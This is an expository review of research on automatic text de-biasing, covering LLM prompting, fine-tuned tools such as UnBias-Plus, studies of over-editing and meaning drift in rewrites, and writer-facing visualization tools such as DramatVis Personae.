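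The bias standard was also stricter than many users would want. The researchers counted gendered words as needing change even when they referred to a real person, partly because translation software often gets people's gender wrong. Under this rule, "Marie Curie and her husband" would become "Marie Curie and their husband" in English, which removes an undisputed fact and is harder to follow.

Developers working on other languages have taken other approaches. *GeNRe* (2025) describes a French rewriter that uses collective nouns, so that "the soldiers," which is masculine in French, might become "the army." This avoids unfamiliar spellings, but an army is not quite the same as some soldiers. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) describes training language models to use gender-fair wording in Polish. This would make a separate rewriter unnecessary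 for text that those models produce, but it wouldn't help with text that people write themselves.

### Instructions for a large language model

A developer who uses a large language model doesn't need pairs of biased and neutral sentences, because the prompt can include as much of the bias standard as the developer has put into words. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), which compares language models with Wikipedia's editors, uses a prompt that contains rules from the NPOV policy, such as avoiding judgmental language and stereotypes, and an instruction to make only "minimal changes."

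Small differences in a prompt can produce very different edits. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this with ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. They wrote two prompts for o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Each prompt contained a task description, eight rules, an answer format and three worked examples. In both, they told the model to keep all the facts, preserve criticism while making it less emotional, and make at most two edits per sentence unless more were strictly necessary.

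The first prompt let the model only replace emotional words with milder ones. The second let it rephrase whole sentences in a way that "aligns with a conservative communication style."

| Version | Headline |
|---|---|
| Original | Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate |
| Word swaps | Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate |
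| Rephrased | Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination |

Neither rewrite is very good. The article was about an executive order, which is an action, so "criticism" is a poor substitute for "attack." The rephrased headline presents the accusation as an opinion, which is often the right fix, but without identifying whose opinion it is.

Readers nevertheless found the rephrased headlines more trustworthy. In the first experiment, 176 conservatives rated headlines with word swaps as no more trustworthy and no less biased than the originals. In the second, another 176 conservatives rated the rephrased headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy than the originals on a seven-point scale. Liberals' ratings also rose, by 0.16 points.

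The second prompt was meant to make liberal headlines acceptable to conservatives, and a headline can be acceptable to them without being neutral, so the result doesn't show that rephrasing removes more bias. Rephrasing may also have made the headlines less accurate. When other conservative raters compared each headline with its original, they said that a factual claim had changed in 38% of cases, compared with 24% for the word swaps.

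Feroz and Kunst wrote the prompts by trial and error, checking the resulting headlines and revising the rules until the headlines were what they wanted. Even with the same prompt, o3-mini's output varies from one run to the next, so an editor who runs an article through such a system twice may get two different versions, both presented as neutral.

Sometimes a model correctly follows a bad rule. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (Kuo, Chu and colleagues, 2025) presents prompts for removing racial bias from crime reports. The strictest prompt gives "The individual made inappropriate comments" as the correct way to report that someone used racial slurs. It also tells the model to focus on actions over motives when the motive involves bias. If a newspaper used this prompt on a report of a racist attack, readers would no longer learn that the attack was racist.

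Kuo and colleagues justify the rule by saying that the tool is for people who are sensitive to any biased language, even in quotations. The rule may be reasonable for a browser extension that readers choose to install, but it would be a bad one for a newsroom.

Even a well-written prompt can't make up for facts missing from the text. Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, address this by using several articles with different political leanings. Their software maps the events in each article, the relations between them and the moral opinions the article expresses about them. It then links mentions of the same event in different articles. If a liberal outlet covers a protester's injury and a conservative one covers a broken shop window, the map can include both. A language model then uses the map to write a neutral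 summary. This addresses bias in the selection of facts, which rewriting a single article can't do. But the result is a new text, so it's more useful to a reader who wants an overview than to a writer who wants to improve a draft.

### Critique and revision

A developer can also have the model criticize a draft before rewriting it. This involves no training, because the draft and the criticism become part of the input for the next step.

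The prompt in *Self-Debias* (2026) contains a question and an example answer. The model has to write out any stereotypes or unfair assumptions in the answer, plan a better answer and then write it. The prompt also requires the new answer to be logical and to address the question, since a model could otherwise remove every stereotype by saying almost nothing.

*MIRAGE* (2026), a study of anti-Muslim bias in language models, uses a more specific test. After the model has written a response, a second prompt asks whether the response would have been the same if the person's religion or culture had been different. If not, the model has to revise it.

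Both papers apply these prompts to text that a model has written, but an editor could also use them on a person's draft. If "imam" becomes "vicar" in the sentence "The new imam is surprisingly well educated," a reader would wonder why "surprisingly" is there, which suggests that the writer had assumed something about imams. This substitution test works less well when religion is relevant. A profile of a Muslim runner might describe how she trains while fasting for Ramadan, and a model that applied the test literally would cut that detail because it wouldn't appear in a profile of a Methodist runner.

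There is also a more general problem, which is that the model is checking its own work. Kuo and colleagues used one model, GPT-4o mini, to find biased paragraphs, rewrite them and check the results. They also asked people to judge the rewritten paragraphs. With the strictest prompt, these were the shares that had no bias left:

| Bias in the original paragraph | According to GPT-4o mini | According to people |
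|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90.0% | 56.4% |
| Extreme | 86.4% | 44.8% |

If a program kept revising until the model found no more bias, it would often stop too early by human standards.

Feroz and Kunst found something similar when they gave o3-mini each participant's age, politics and other characteristics and had it rate the same headlines as that person. The simulated conservatives rated the headlines with word swaps as 0.44 points less biased than the originals, on a scale from 0 to 6. The real conservatives' ratings fell by only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance. Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, also predicted improvements that didn't occur.

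Similarly, an earlier study, *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing* (Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues, 2024), found that chatbots were worse than experts at judging the quality of rewritten news. All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better judges. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a rewriter works should ask people who were not involved in building it.

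### UnBias-Plus

Prompting leaves the language model unchanged. Developers can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. The Vector Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Toronto, did this for UnBias-Plus, the toolkit it released in June 2026. Its earlier toolkit used BERT, the related model RoBERTa and the larger Llama 2, according to the *UnBIAS Toolkit Documentation*. In UnBias-Plus, one fine-tuned language model finds the bias, explains it and rewrites the text. Radwan and colleagues built two versions of this model from Qwen, a family of open models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Users can choose the version with about 4 billion adjustable settings or the one with about 8 billion.

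The software puts the user's text into a prompt, and the model returns an analysis in a fixed format that other programs can read. Ordinary code then works out where in the text each biased passage begins and ends. The output contains the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Bias found | Whether the text contains any bias |
| Original | The words of each biased passage |
| Position | Where the passage starts and ends, counted in characters |
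| Bias type | For example, loaded language or framing |
| Severity | For example, medium or high |
| Reasoning | An explanation in one or two sentences |
| Replacement | Neutral wording for that passage |
| Full rewrite | A neutral version of the whole text |

In an example from the Vector Institute's documentation, the software flags "devastate" as high-severity loaded language because it implies that severe harm is certain, and "everyone knows" as medium-severity framing because it presents an unsupported claim as common knowledge. A writer can check both explanations against the facts, but the software does not, and a persuasive explanation can accompany a mistaken flag.

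Another example, from the tool's home page (the Vector Institute's *Bias detection · open source*), is less convincing. The software changes "The committee described the applicant as bossy" to "The committee described the applicant as authoritative." People do apply "bossy" unfairly to women, so the flag makes sense. But the sentence reports what the committee said. If the committee said "bossy," the new sentence is false, turns a criticism into something close to a compliment, and hides the committee's bias from the reader. It might be better to leave the sentence alone or to ask the committee what the applicant had done.

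Radwan and colleagues tested both versions on 350 samples from BABE, half of them biased. GPT-4o mini judged most of the results. In the table, scores without a percent sign are out of 5, and higher is better except in the last two rows.

| Measure | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Meaning preserved in biased text | 4.09 | 4.18 |
| Quality of the full rewrite | 3.15 | 3.08 |
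| Recognizing unbiased text, mean | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Recognizing unbiased text, median | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Avoiding needless edits to unbiased text | 3.97 | 4.44 |
| Biased words found | 85% | 71% |
| Quality of replacements for single passages | 3.88 | 3.58 |
| Invented content | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Repeated content | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The smaller model found more of the biased words and suggested better replacements, but it was much worse at leaving unbiased text alone. According to the Vector Institute's public leaderboard, a median of 2 for recognizing unbiased text means that a model labels such text as biased more than half the time. Several newer 8B versions on the leaderboard score 5, although the original also scored only 2.

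The better model depends on how the output is used. If an editor reviews each flag, the 4B model may be the better choice, because mistaken flags are easier to catch than omissions. If the software publishes its rewrites without review, the 8B model would be safer, because each mistaken flag can damage a sentence that was fine, but it would leave more biased words in place. Even the 8B model's 3.6% rate of invented content would be too high for a newspaper that publishes rewrites unread.

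The scores for bias removed may also be too generous, because the judge, GPT-4o mini, was much more lenient than people in Kuo's experiment, although there it was assessing its own rewrites. AutoJourn's 91.5% is not evidence that it removes more bias than UnBias-Plus, because that figure measures the change in a classifier's probability.

Switching UnBias-Plus between assisted review and automatic rewriting requires no further training. A newspaper could show its editors the flagged passages and explanations but hide the full rewrite, so that they would have to consider each passage separately. It could also hide the replacements and have the editors write their own. Or it could publish the full rewrite directly on its website. The online demo shows the highlighted passages and the full rewrite together. The Vector Institute's *Detect and neutralize bias in text*, the page that hosts the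 demo, warns users that the results are "indicative rather than definitive."

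## What automatic rewriting changes besides the bias

When UnBias-Plus changed "bossy" to "authoritative," it removed a loaded word but also misreported what the committee had said. Many side effects of automatic rewriting are harder to spot, such as a dropped reason, "may" changed to "can," or a plain sentence made formal. Over-editing, which means changing more of a text than removing the bias requires, makes these side effects more likely because each extra change can introduce one.

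*Seeing Like an AI*, by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan, is probably the most detailed study of over-editing in text de-biasing. The researchers tested whether language models can follow Wikipedia's neutrality policy as its editors do, with separate tests for recognizing biased sentences and rewriting them.

### Recognizing a biased sentence

In the recognition test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium labelled 300 sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus as "biased" or "neutral". Half the sentences were biased originals and half were edited versions. The prompts either left neutrality undefined, included Wikipedia's policy, or included a version of the policy that covered only wording. The researchers tried each type of prompt with and without ten labelled examples, which made 18 combinations of model and prompt.

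The models were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 did best, averaging 61%, and reached 64% when the researchers had it reason step by step and gave it worked examples. Including Wikipedia's policy in the prompt made no significant difference, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to set a bias standard that way.

The models also erred in different ways. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of the sentences biased, although only half were. Mistral Medium more often labeled biased sentences neutral than the reverse, and GPT-4's errors were about evenly split. A newspaper that switched models would therefore change its standard for bias, even if it kept the same prompt.

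Some of the errors reflect the difficulty of the test. The corpus labels a sentence "neutral" because one editor left it that way, and it labels some sentences "biased" that look harmless out of context, such as one saying that people can see far over the plains of Illinois "on a clear day." Dadu and colleagues scored higher on the same corpus with models trained on it, so learning from editors' past decisions probably helps, although the two tests weren't identical.

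The models did better when a sentence contained an obviously loaded word such as "brilliant," but relying on such words also caused errors. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite" for not supporting armed guards in schools while his children had armed protection. The models labelled the sentence biased, and GPT-4's explanation was that "hypocrite" was "an opinion stated as a fact." But the sentence clearly attributed that opinion to the advertisement. Mistral Medium made the same mistake with a sentence about Iran's rulers, who had denounced the necktie as a "decadent symbol of western oppression."

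An editor can often fix an opinion stated as fact by naming the person who holds it. In these sentences the writer had already done that, so a rewriter that replaced "hypocrite" with a milder word would make the sentence less accurate without making it more neutral.

### Edit precision and edit recall

To measure over-editing, the researchers compared the words the software removed from a sentence (set A) with those a Wikipedia editor removed (set B). A replaced word counts as removed. The overlap, A ∩ B, contains the words that both removed.

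edit precision = |A ∩ B| / |A|

edit recall = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Edit precision is the share of the software's removals that the editor also made, so it falls when the software removes words that the editor kept. Edit recall is the share of the editor's removals that the software also made, so it falls when the software misses some. The researchers left out punctuation and very common words such as "they" and "of."

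One sentence in the study began with "Unfortunately" and said that residents of Java rarely used a certain language, especially because they thought it out of date. The only word the editor removed was "unfortunately." GPT-4 removed "unfortunately," "especially" and "think," which gives these scores:

edit precision = 1/3 ≈ 0.33

edit recall = 1/1 = 1

The recall is perfect because GPT-4 removed the word that the editor objected to. The precision is low because two of its three removals were unnecessary, and they changed the meaning. The writer had given a definite reason why people rarely used the language and said who thought it was old-fashioned. In GPT-4's version, people rarely used it "possibly because it is perceived as" out of date, which makes the reason uncertain and omits who holds that opinion.

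With another prompt, GPT-4 criticized the sentence before rewriting it, and the result was worse. It replaced the reason with the vague phrase "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences." By the same count, GPT-4 removed five words, including "rarely" and "date," so its precision fell to 1/5, while its recall stayed at 1.

Neither measure accounts for what the software adds. In a caption that credited a picture to "the noted photographer Mathew Brady," the editor deleted "noted." GPT-4 did too, but added that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography." This edit would score 1 on both measures, although the caption praises Brady more than before.

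### How much GPT-4 changed

GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased sentences with each of four prompts, producing 800 versions. Two prompts asked for a rewrite directly, and the other two asked for a critique first. One prompt of each kind also included the instruction "change as few words as possible."

On average, edit recall was 0.79 and edit precision 0.37. GPT-4 changed 13.9 words per sentence, counting both additions and removals, while the Wikipedia editors changed 3.8. The results varied a lot with the prompt:

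| Prompt | Told to change few words | Words changed | Edit precision | Edit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then rewrite | No | 25.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Critique, then rewrite | Yes | 12.9 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Direct rewrite | No | 10.5 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Direct rewrite | Yes | 6.2 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia editors | – | 3.8 | – | – |

With the direct prompt, telling GPT-4 to change few words reduced the number of words it changed by about 40%, but the share of the editors' removals that it also made fell from 0.77 to 0.67. GPT-4 still changed more than the editors did, and they had kept more than half of the words it removed.

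GPT-4 also added more words than it removed, adding 8.0 per sentence and removing 5.8. The editors mostly deleted, removing 2.4 words per sentence and adding 1.4. After a critique and with no limit on changes, GPT-4's sentences averaged 47 words, compared with 27.5 for the editors' versions. Deleting is often safer, because a sentence rarely needs a word like "unfortunately," while added text can introduce false claims.

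Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites for additions and removals that had nothing to do with neutrality. They found additions in 14 and removals in three, but no invented facts. Most of the additions were needless hedges. For example, GPT-4 added that the level of support "can vary and should be verified" to a sentence about which operating systems supported a feature. This is harmless but uninformative, and an editor would still have to remove it.

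The best of the four prompts depends on whether a needless change is worse than a missed one. A standard way to combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one score is

F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

where a value of β below 1 gives more weight to precision and a value above 1 gives more weight to recall. With β = 0.5, the direct prompt with the limit on changes comes first, at 0.50, and the critique prompt without a limit comes last, at 0.34. With β = 2, the limited direct prompt drops to last place, at 0.62, just behind the other three, and the limited critique prompt leads with 0.65.

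Researchers who build grammar checkers have faced the same choice. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that the standard tests favor precision because suggesting a wrong correction is worse than ignoring an error. The argument is at least as strong for an end-to-end rewriter, which makes its changes without anyone's approval.

### When the editor's version is worse

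Edit precision and recall both compare a rewrite with the Wikipedia editor's version, which is sometimes wrong. One sentence said that a clinic offering acupuncture and herbal medicine "can treat" many health conditions. The editor changed this to "treats," which makes the clinic sound even more effective. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in another. Neither version presents the treatments as effective, so GPT-4 arguably followed the neutrality policy better than the editor did. "Claims" suggests some doubt, and "offers treatment for" might be better still.

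The researchers' second example, about a wrestler, is less convincing. The editor kept the word "gimmick," while GPT-4 replaced it with "persona" after a critique. The researchers count the change in GPT-4's favor, and "gimmick" sounds dismissive to most readers. But wrestling fans and journalists routinely use the word for a wrestler's character, without meaning it as an insult. An editor who knew this would have had good reason to keep it.

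GPT-4 also made changes that were hard to justify under any standard. In a sentence about a lawsuit over spilled coffee, the original said that jurors "learned at the trial" that coffee as hot as McDonald's served it "may produce" third-degree burns. After a critique, GPT-4 wrote that "it was reported during the trial" that such coffee "can cause" them. The rewrite removes the jury and makes the statement about burns sound a little more certain, and neither change has anything to do with neutrality.

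### Newer models

*Seeing Like an AI* was published in its final form in May 2026, but the models it tested date from 2023 and early 2024. In *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bayer and Bri call GPT-3.5 "rather dated." Nobody seems to have published a repeat with current models, which may well recognize bias better, but models from 2026 still over-edit on related tasks.

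Over-editing is especially easy to test in computer code, because researchers can know the smallest change that fixes a bug. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting repaired 82% of the programs on its first attempt, but it made more than four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7, which also repaired programs well. A model can therefore be good at the task without over-editing this much, and a publisher could choose a model partly for how few unnecessary changes it makes.

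Translation is closer to ordinary editing. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared how people and models corrected translations drafted by people. The human editors changed 52.2% of the segments, while the models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, changed between 87% and 99%. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) may help explain these figures. When models revised a translation, they were no more likely to change words the translating model had been unsure about than other words. They seemed to polish the whole text, whereas a human editor usually looks for faults and fixes them.

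A model told to edit one passage may change others as well. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), models had to improve the same part of a scientific abstract that a person had edited, but they often changed other sentences too. Stricter instructions brought their edits closer to the human ones, but the weakest abstracts then improved less. GPT-4 showed a similar trade-off with Wikipedia sentences.

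Developers can also train a model to make smaller edits. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) worked on online arguments that contained personal attacks, excessive emotion or unclear reasoning. Fixing these problems overlaps with removing loaded language. They noticed that people usually group related changes into one edit that makes sense on its own. Language models tend to scatter changes across a sentence, so accepting one and rejecting another can break the grammar.

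During training, the model proposed a set of edits and received a score:

R = α · r_arg + (1 − α) · r_edit

Here r_edit is the share of edits that pass three tests: the sentence still means roughly the same, its grammar is no worse, and the pattern of additions and deletions resembles human editing. r_arg measures how appropriate the whole argument is after the software applies only the edits that passed, and α sets the balance between r_edit and r_arg. A model can't get a high score by rewriting everything, because edits that fail the tests lower r_edit and leave r_arg unchanged.

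Ziegenbein and colleagues report that their method made much more human-like edits than earlier methods, and that several rounds of small edits made the arguments almost as appropriate as a full rewrite did. A reviewer can also accept or reject each edit separately. The researchers used a small model from 2024, so the method doesn't need the latest technology. To adapt it to a particular bias standard, someone would still have to replace the appropriateness classifier with one for bias.

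### Changed arguments in longer texts

An automatic rewriter can do more damage to a whole essay or article than to a single sentence from Wikipedia, because it can also drop an objection or reverse a conclusion. Most research on such changes concerns general revision, in which someone asks a model to improve a text but doesn't mention bias.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares students' revisions of their own essays with revisions by language models. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays arguing for or against self-driving cars, then revised them after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

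One student listed arguments on both sides before deciding in favor of the cars. The arguments against included lost profits in other industries and situations the technology couldn't handle. GPT-5 mini kept the main arguments in favor but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was "imperfect" and needed more development and regulation. The conclusion stayed the same, but readers could no longer see what the student had weighed against it. If a newspaper had wanted a balanced text, the revision would have made the draft more biased.

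A second student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons," so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku, instructed to revise for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits," which is nearly the opposite, but still concluded that America wasn't ready. It had also received the expert's comments, and such comments covered claims and evidence as well as language, so some of the changes beyond grammar may have been attempts to follow them.

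To measure changes across all the essays, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how far each revision had moved it. When the models worked without the expert's comments, the shifts were as follows:

| Model | Grammar prompt | "Minimal" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models alter the meaning substantially even when someone asks for minimal edits. But their "minimal" prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which allows the model to replace every sentence. The meaning shifted much less with the grammar prompt, which suggests that a narrow instruction helps a lot, though the reversed argument about drawbacks shows that it doesn't always preserve the meaning.

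In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, and about half of those relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among these heavy users than among the people without access. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. Participants decided how much to use the model, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more, which makes the result weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests.

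An essay that takes no side may be free of bias and still be a poor replacement for one that does. An editor who asks a model to remove the insults from an opinion column presumably wants to keep the opinion.

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion, partly from the same collection of student essays. They had several models improve arguments and compared the texts before and after using 57 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and persuasiveness. They looked most closely at a version of Llama 3.1. Its revisions of the student essays had fewer sentences and longer words, and its revisions across all the collections were slightly more neutral in tone. Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised text 79% of the time. Huber and Niklaus say that the texts kept their meaning.

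Some of Huber and Niklaus's own results make this doubtful. In the self-driving essays, the number of sentences that gave a reason for a claim fell by five to nine per essay. This drop may be mostly harmless, because the model often merged sentences and the software counted each sentence only once, however many reasons it contained. But when an essay cited sources, the model sometimes added made-up ones. Huber and Niklaus checked only ten texts per collection by hand for changes, so they could easily have missed a reversed claim.

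Neither research team went through the essays claim by claim. A more direct test would be to list the claims in each original, with the evidence for them, and have a person check whether each one is still in the rewritten version. This would be slow, but it would distinguish harmlessly merging two sentences from dropping an objection.

### Loss of voice

A rewrite can also keep every claim but sound like someone else. This matters a great deal in memoirs, interviews and fiction, but little in an encyclopedia, where many people write one article and readers don't expect a particular author's voice.

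van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, studied 300 personal stories, including posts from Reddit and transcripts of spoken interviews. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story with three prompts. One asked the model to "improve" the story while preserving its meaning, another asked it only to "rewrite" the story, and the last asked it to improve the story "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone." The study tracked 13 features of style, such as contractions, commas and the variety of the vocabulary.

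With the first prompt, all three models changed all 13 features in the same direction. Contractions fell by an average of 31% across the models and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The writing became more formal, with longer and more varied words. In one story about a breakup, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying," which means the same thing but isn't how most people would say it in tears.

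Asking for the author's voice reduced these changes without preventing them. The table shows the average size of the change in standard deviations, where statisticians usually consider 0.8 large:

| Model | "Improve" | "Improve," preserving voice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 | 33% |

The request limited what the models added more than what they removed. The increases in emotional words and word length shrank by about 55%, whereas the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10–15%. Sometimes the request backfired. One person had described messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy. Claude was supposed to preserve the author's voice, but it apparently treated "voice" as something to perform, adding "Something inside me shifted" and several more lines in the same literary style.

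Rewriting also made the stories harder to tell apart. The study tried to match each rewritten story to its original among the 300 by features of style. With the "improve" prompt, the match was correct for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. If a magazine used Gemini to rewrite all its submissions, its contributors might well begin to sound alike.

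These are statistical measures, and van Nuenen did not test whether readers notice the differences. The study also found that the rewritten stories stayed close to the originals in meaning, with a similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for unrelated texts. This seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, who used the same program to turn texts into numbers and concluded that meaning changed, but a high score for a whole text doesn't rule out a serious change in one sentence. If a model reversed the statement "the perks do not outweigh the cons", a long essay about self-driving cars would still have the same topic and most of the same words.

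### What carries over to text de-biasing

Asking a model to "improve" a story gives it much more freedom to change vocabulary and rhythm than asking it to remove biased words should. The average shifts in these studies therefore probably overstate what a careful de-biasing prompt would do. They are more relevant to vague requests such as "make this neutral," or to tools that rewrite whole articles.

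De-biasing is meant to make some changes that would count as damage in a personal story. Deleting "unfortunately" is usually correct in an encyclopedia, but in a diary it removes part of the writer's voice. The more neutral tone that Huber and Niklaus measured would suit a news report but possibly not a campaign speech.

Automatic rewriting can also make text less neutral. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for general revisions, the models used more positive words and more negative words than the students had. A prompt that asks for neutral language would probably prevent most of this, but the result shows that these models don't write neutrally by default.

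Reversing an argument or losing an objection damages a text whatever standard of bias is used, and some direct evidence shows that de-biasing causes similar problems. According to Feroz and Kunst's summary of a 2024 test by Schlicht and colleagues, chatbots working on news articles often introduced factual errors, changed the meaning in context and made unnecessary changes of style. Those chatbots were also older models, but newer ones made the same kind of errors in general revision.

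A rewriter could also shift the opinions in what it rewrites slightly in one direction, which nobody would notice in a single article. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a way to look for this in social media posts by estimating the average shift each model introduces on each topic when it "improves" them. A newspaper could test its own rewriter this way. If articles on immigration consistently came out slightly more favorable to one side, the rewriter would be adding its own bias.

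### Whether to trust readers or editors

Judged against the revisions of Wikipedia's editors, GPT-4 changed far too much, but readers preferred its versions. The Michigan researchers recruited 147 Americans online, gave them a short lesson on neutral language and showed each of them ten biased sentences. Each sentence came with two unlabeled revisions, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4. GPT-4's revisions all came from the prompts that limited the number of changes.

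The participants judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70% of the time, whether or not it had written a critique first. They also judged it more fluent, 65% of the time with the direct prompt and 57% with the critique prompt. In a smaller trial, 20 people could also rate the two versions equal. They still preferred GPT-4's direct rewrites, by 56% to 15%, and rated the rest equal.

There is a good case for taking these readers seriously, because articles are written for readers and a word does harm mainly through its effect on them. A single editor's decision is also an unreliable standard, as the herbal clinic example shows. The preference doesn't seem to come from people who misunderstood the task, since participants who answered all three practice questions correctly chose GPT-4's version even more often, 75% of the time.

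But the participants saw one sentence without the article or its sources, so they could not tell whether a revision had changed a true statement into a false one that sounded fair. Fluency may also have influenced their judgments of neutrality, because GPT-4 corrected grammar and smoothed out awkward phrases, while many editors changed only one word. A fairer comparison would correct the grammar in the editors' versions first.

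The participants judged whether each revision had added or removed information, apart from changes that made the text more neutral. They gave similar answers for GPT-4 and the editors, and thought each had removed information about 40% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that most of GPT-4's extra changes were unnecessary but harmless. That is plausible for single sentences but less reassuring for longer texts, where a missing objection is harder to notice.

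Satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether a text still means what its writer intended. In the experiment on money and happiness, heavy users were as satisfied as other participants, although they felt the essays were less their own. Reviewers preferred Llama's essays 79% of the time, but they were judging which text was better, and an essay can improve in that sense even if it loses a point its author cared about.

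Unlike the participants, editors can read the whole article and look up its sources, and they know what "gimmick" means in wrestling. But Bayer and Bri suggest that Wikipedia editors sometimes make conservative changes to stay on good terms with the original writers, even if a larger change would make the text more neutral. If so, GPT-4's edit precision is low partly because it makes changes that editors avoid out of tact.

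When an editor crosses out one word, the writer can see what the editor objected to and argue about it. If the editor sends back a new sentence instead, the writer has to compare the two versions and work out which changes had anything to do with bias.

Readers are probably better at judging whether a sentence still sounds biased, and someone with access to the facts is better at judging whether it is still true. In a good evaluation, readers would compare versions without knowing who wrote them, and the original writer, or an editor with the sources, would check every changed claim. GPT-4's "provides services for" in the sentence about the clinic would probably do well on this test. Its rewrite of the sentence about Java might please the readers, but the writer would notice that it had turned the reason into a guess.

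## Tools that show evidence and leave the wording to the writer

Some programs only count, chart or highlight features of a text. The writer decides whether anything is wrong and what to write instead, so the program can't over-edit. This approach suits fiction especially well, because a stereotype can run through a whole novel and may be there on purpose.

*DramatVis Personae* (Hoque, Ghai and Elmqvist, 2022) describes a program of the same name that charts how a draft of a novel, screenplay or children's book treats characters from different social groups.

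### What nine writers asked for

The researchers first interviewed nine published writers for about an hour each. One of the two problems that worried the writers most was that women and minority characters often have no influence on the plot. One writer mentioned "Women in Refrigerators," a website by the comics author Gail Simone. Its name comes from a Green Lantern comic in which the hero finds his murdered girlfriend in his refrigerator, and her death serves only to advance his story. The same writer described a test of whether a story would still make sense if a "sexy lamp" replaced a female character. Another cited the Bechdel test, which a story passes if two women in it talk to each other about something other than a man.

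The other problem was stereotyped description. One writer gave the example of Mr. Yunioshi in Truman Capote's *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, who is little more than an irritable neighbor scolding the heroine for forgetting her keys.

Most of the writers already checked their own drafts for such things. They kept track in their heads of who appeared and who met whom, and went back to compare the verbs and adjectives they had used. This gets harder as a book gets longer, especially when characters belong to several groups. Publishers also encourage writers to consult sensitivity readers, who look for misrepresentation but usually see a book only at a late stage.

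All nine writers liked the idea of software that would help, but they advised against a tool that interpreted their work for them. One pointed out that acceptable language about social groups can change within months. Another wanted to write about discrimination against their own community and said it "would be disappointing" if a tool flagged this. The researchers therefore decided that the program would not mark passages as inappropriate or recommend changes.

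### One story, step by step

The researchers demonstrate the program on a retelling of *Sleeping Beauty*. After a writer pastes in a text, the program searches it for names and uses coreference resolution to match pronouns to them. The writer then corrects the list of characters, for example by deleting an institution wrongly listed as a person or by merging two names for the same character.

Next, the writer gives the characters social identities, such as "female" for Princess Aurora and "male" for Prince Florimond. The software doesn't guess these. The writer can also look at combinations such as "white women." One of three writers who tried an early version said this step alone had prompted them to think about how to represent their characters, which they didn't normally plan in advance.

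The main chart is a timeline with a row for each character and a mark for each sentence that mentions them. A bar beside each name shows the total. For texts of more than 500 sentences, the software groups the sentences into 500 passages so that the marks stay readable. The writer can point at a mark to see the passage and check what was counted.

The timeline of characters shows more mentions of Florimond than of Aurora. But if the writer switches it to gender, the female characters together have slightly more mentions than the male ones, presumably because of the fairies and the queen. Both charts are correct, so the writer has to decide which comparison matters, the one in which the heroine seems to get too little attention in her own story or the one in which women as a group do not.

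A second chart links two characters if at least five sentences mention both, with a thicker line for more shared sentences. In the researchers' example, from the film *The Amazing Spider-Man 2*, Gwen Stacy, the hero's girlfriend, has far fewer links than the three main male characters, and her only strong one is to the hero. She also dies in the film, which is close to the pattern behind "Women in Refrigerators."

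Finally, the writer can compare the adjectives and verbs that go with each character or group. The software ranks the words with a simple formula:

weight(w, e) = tf(w, e) / df(w)

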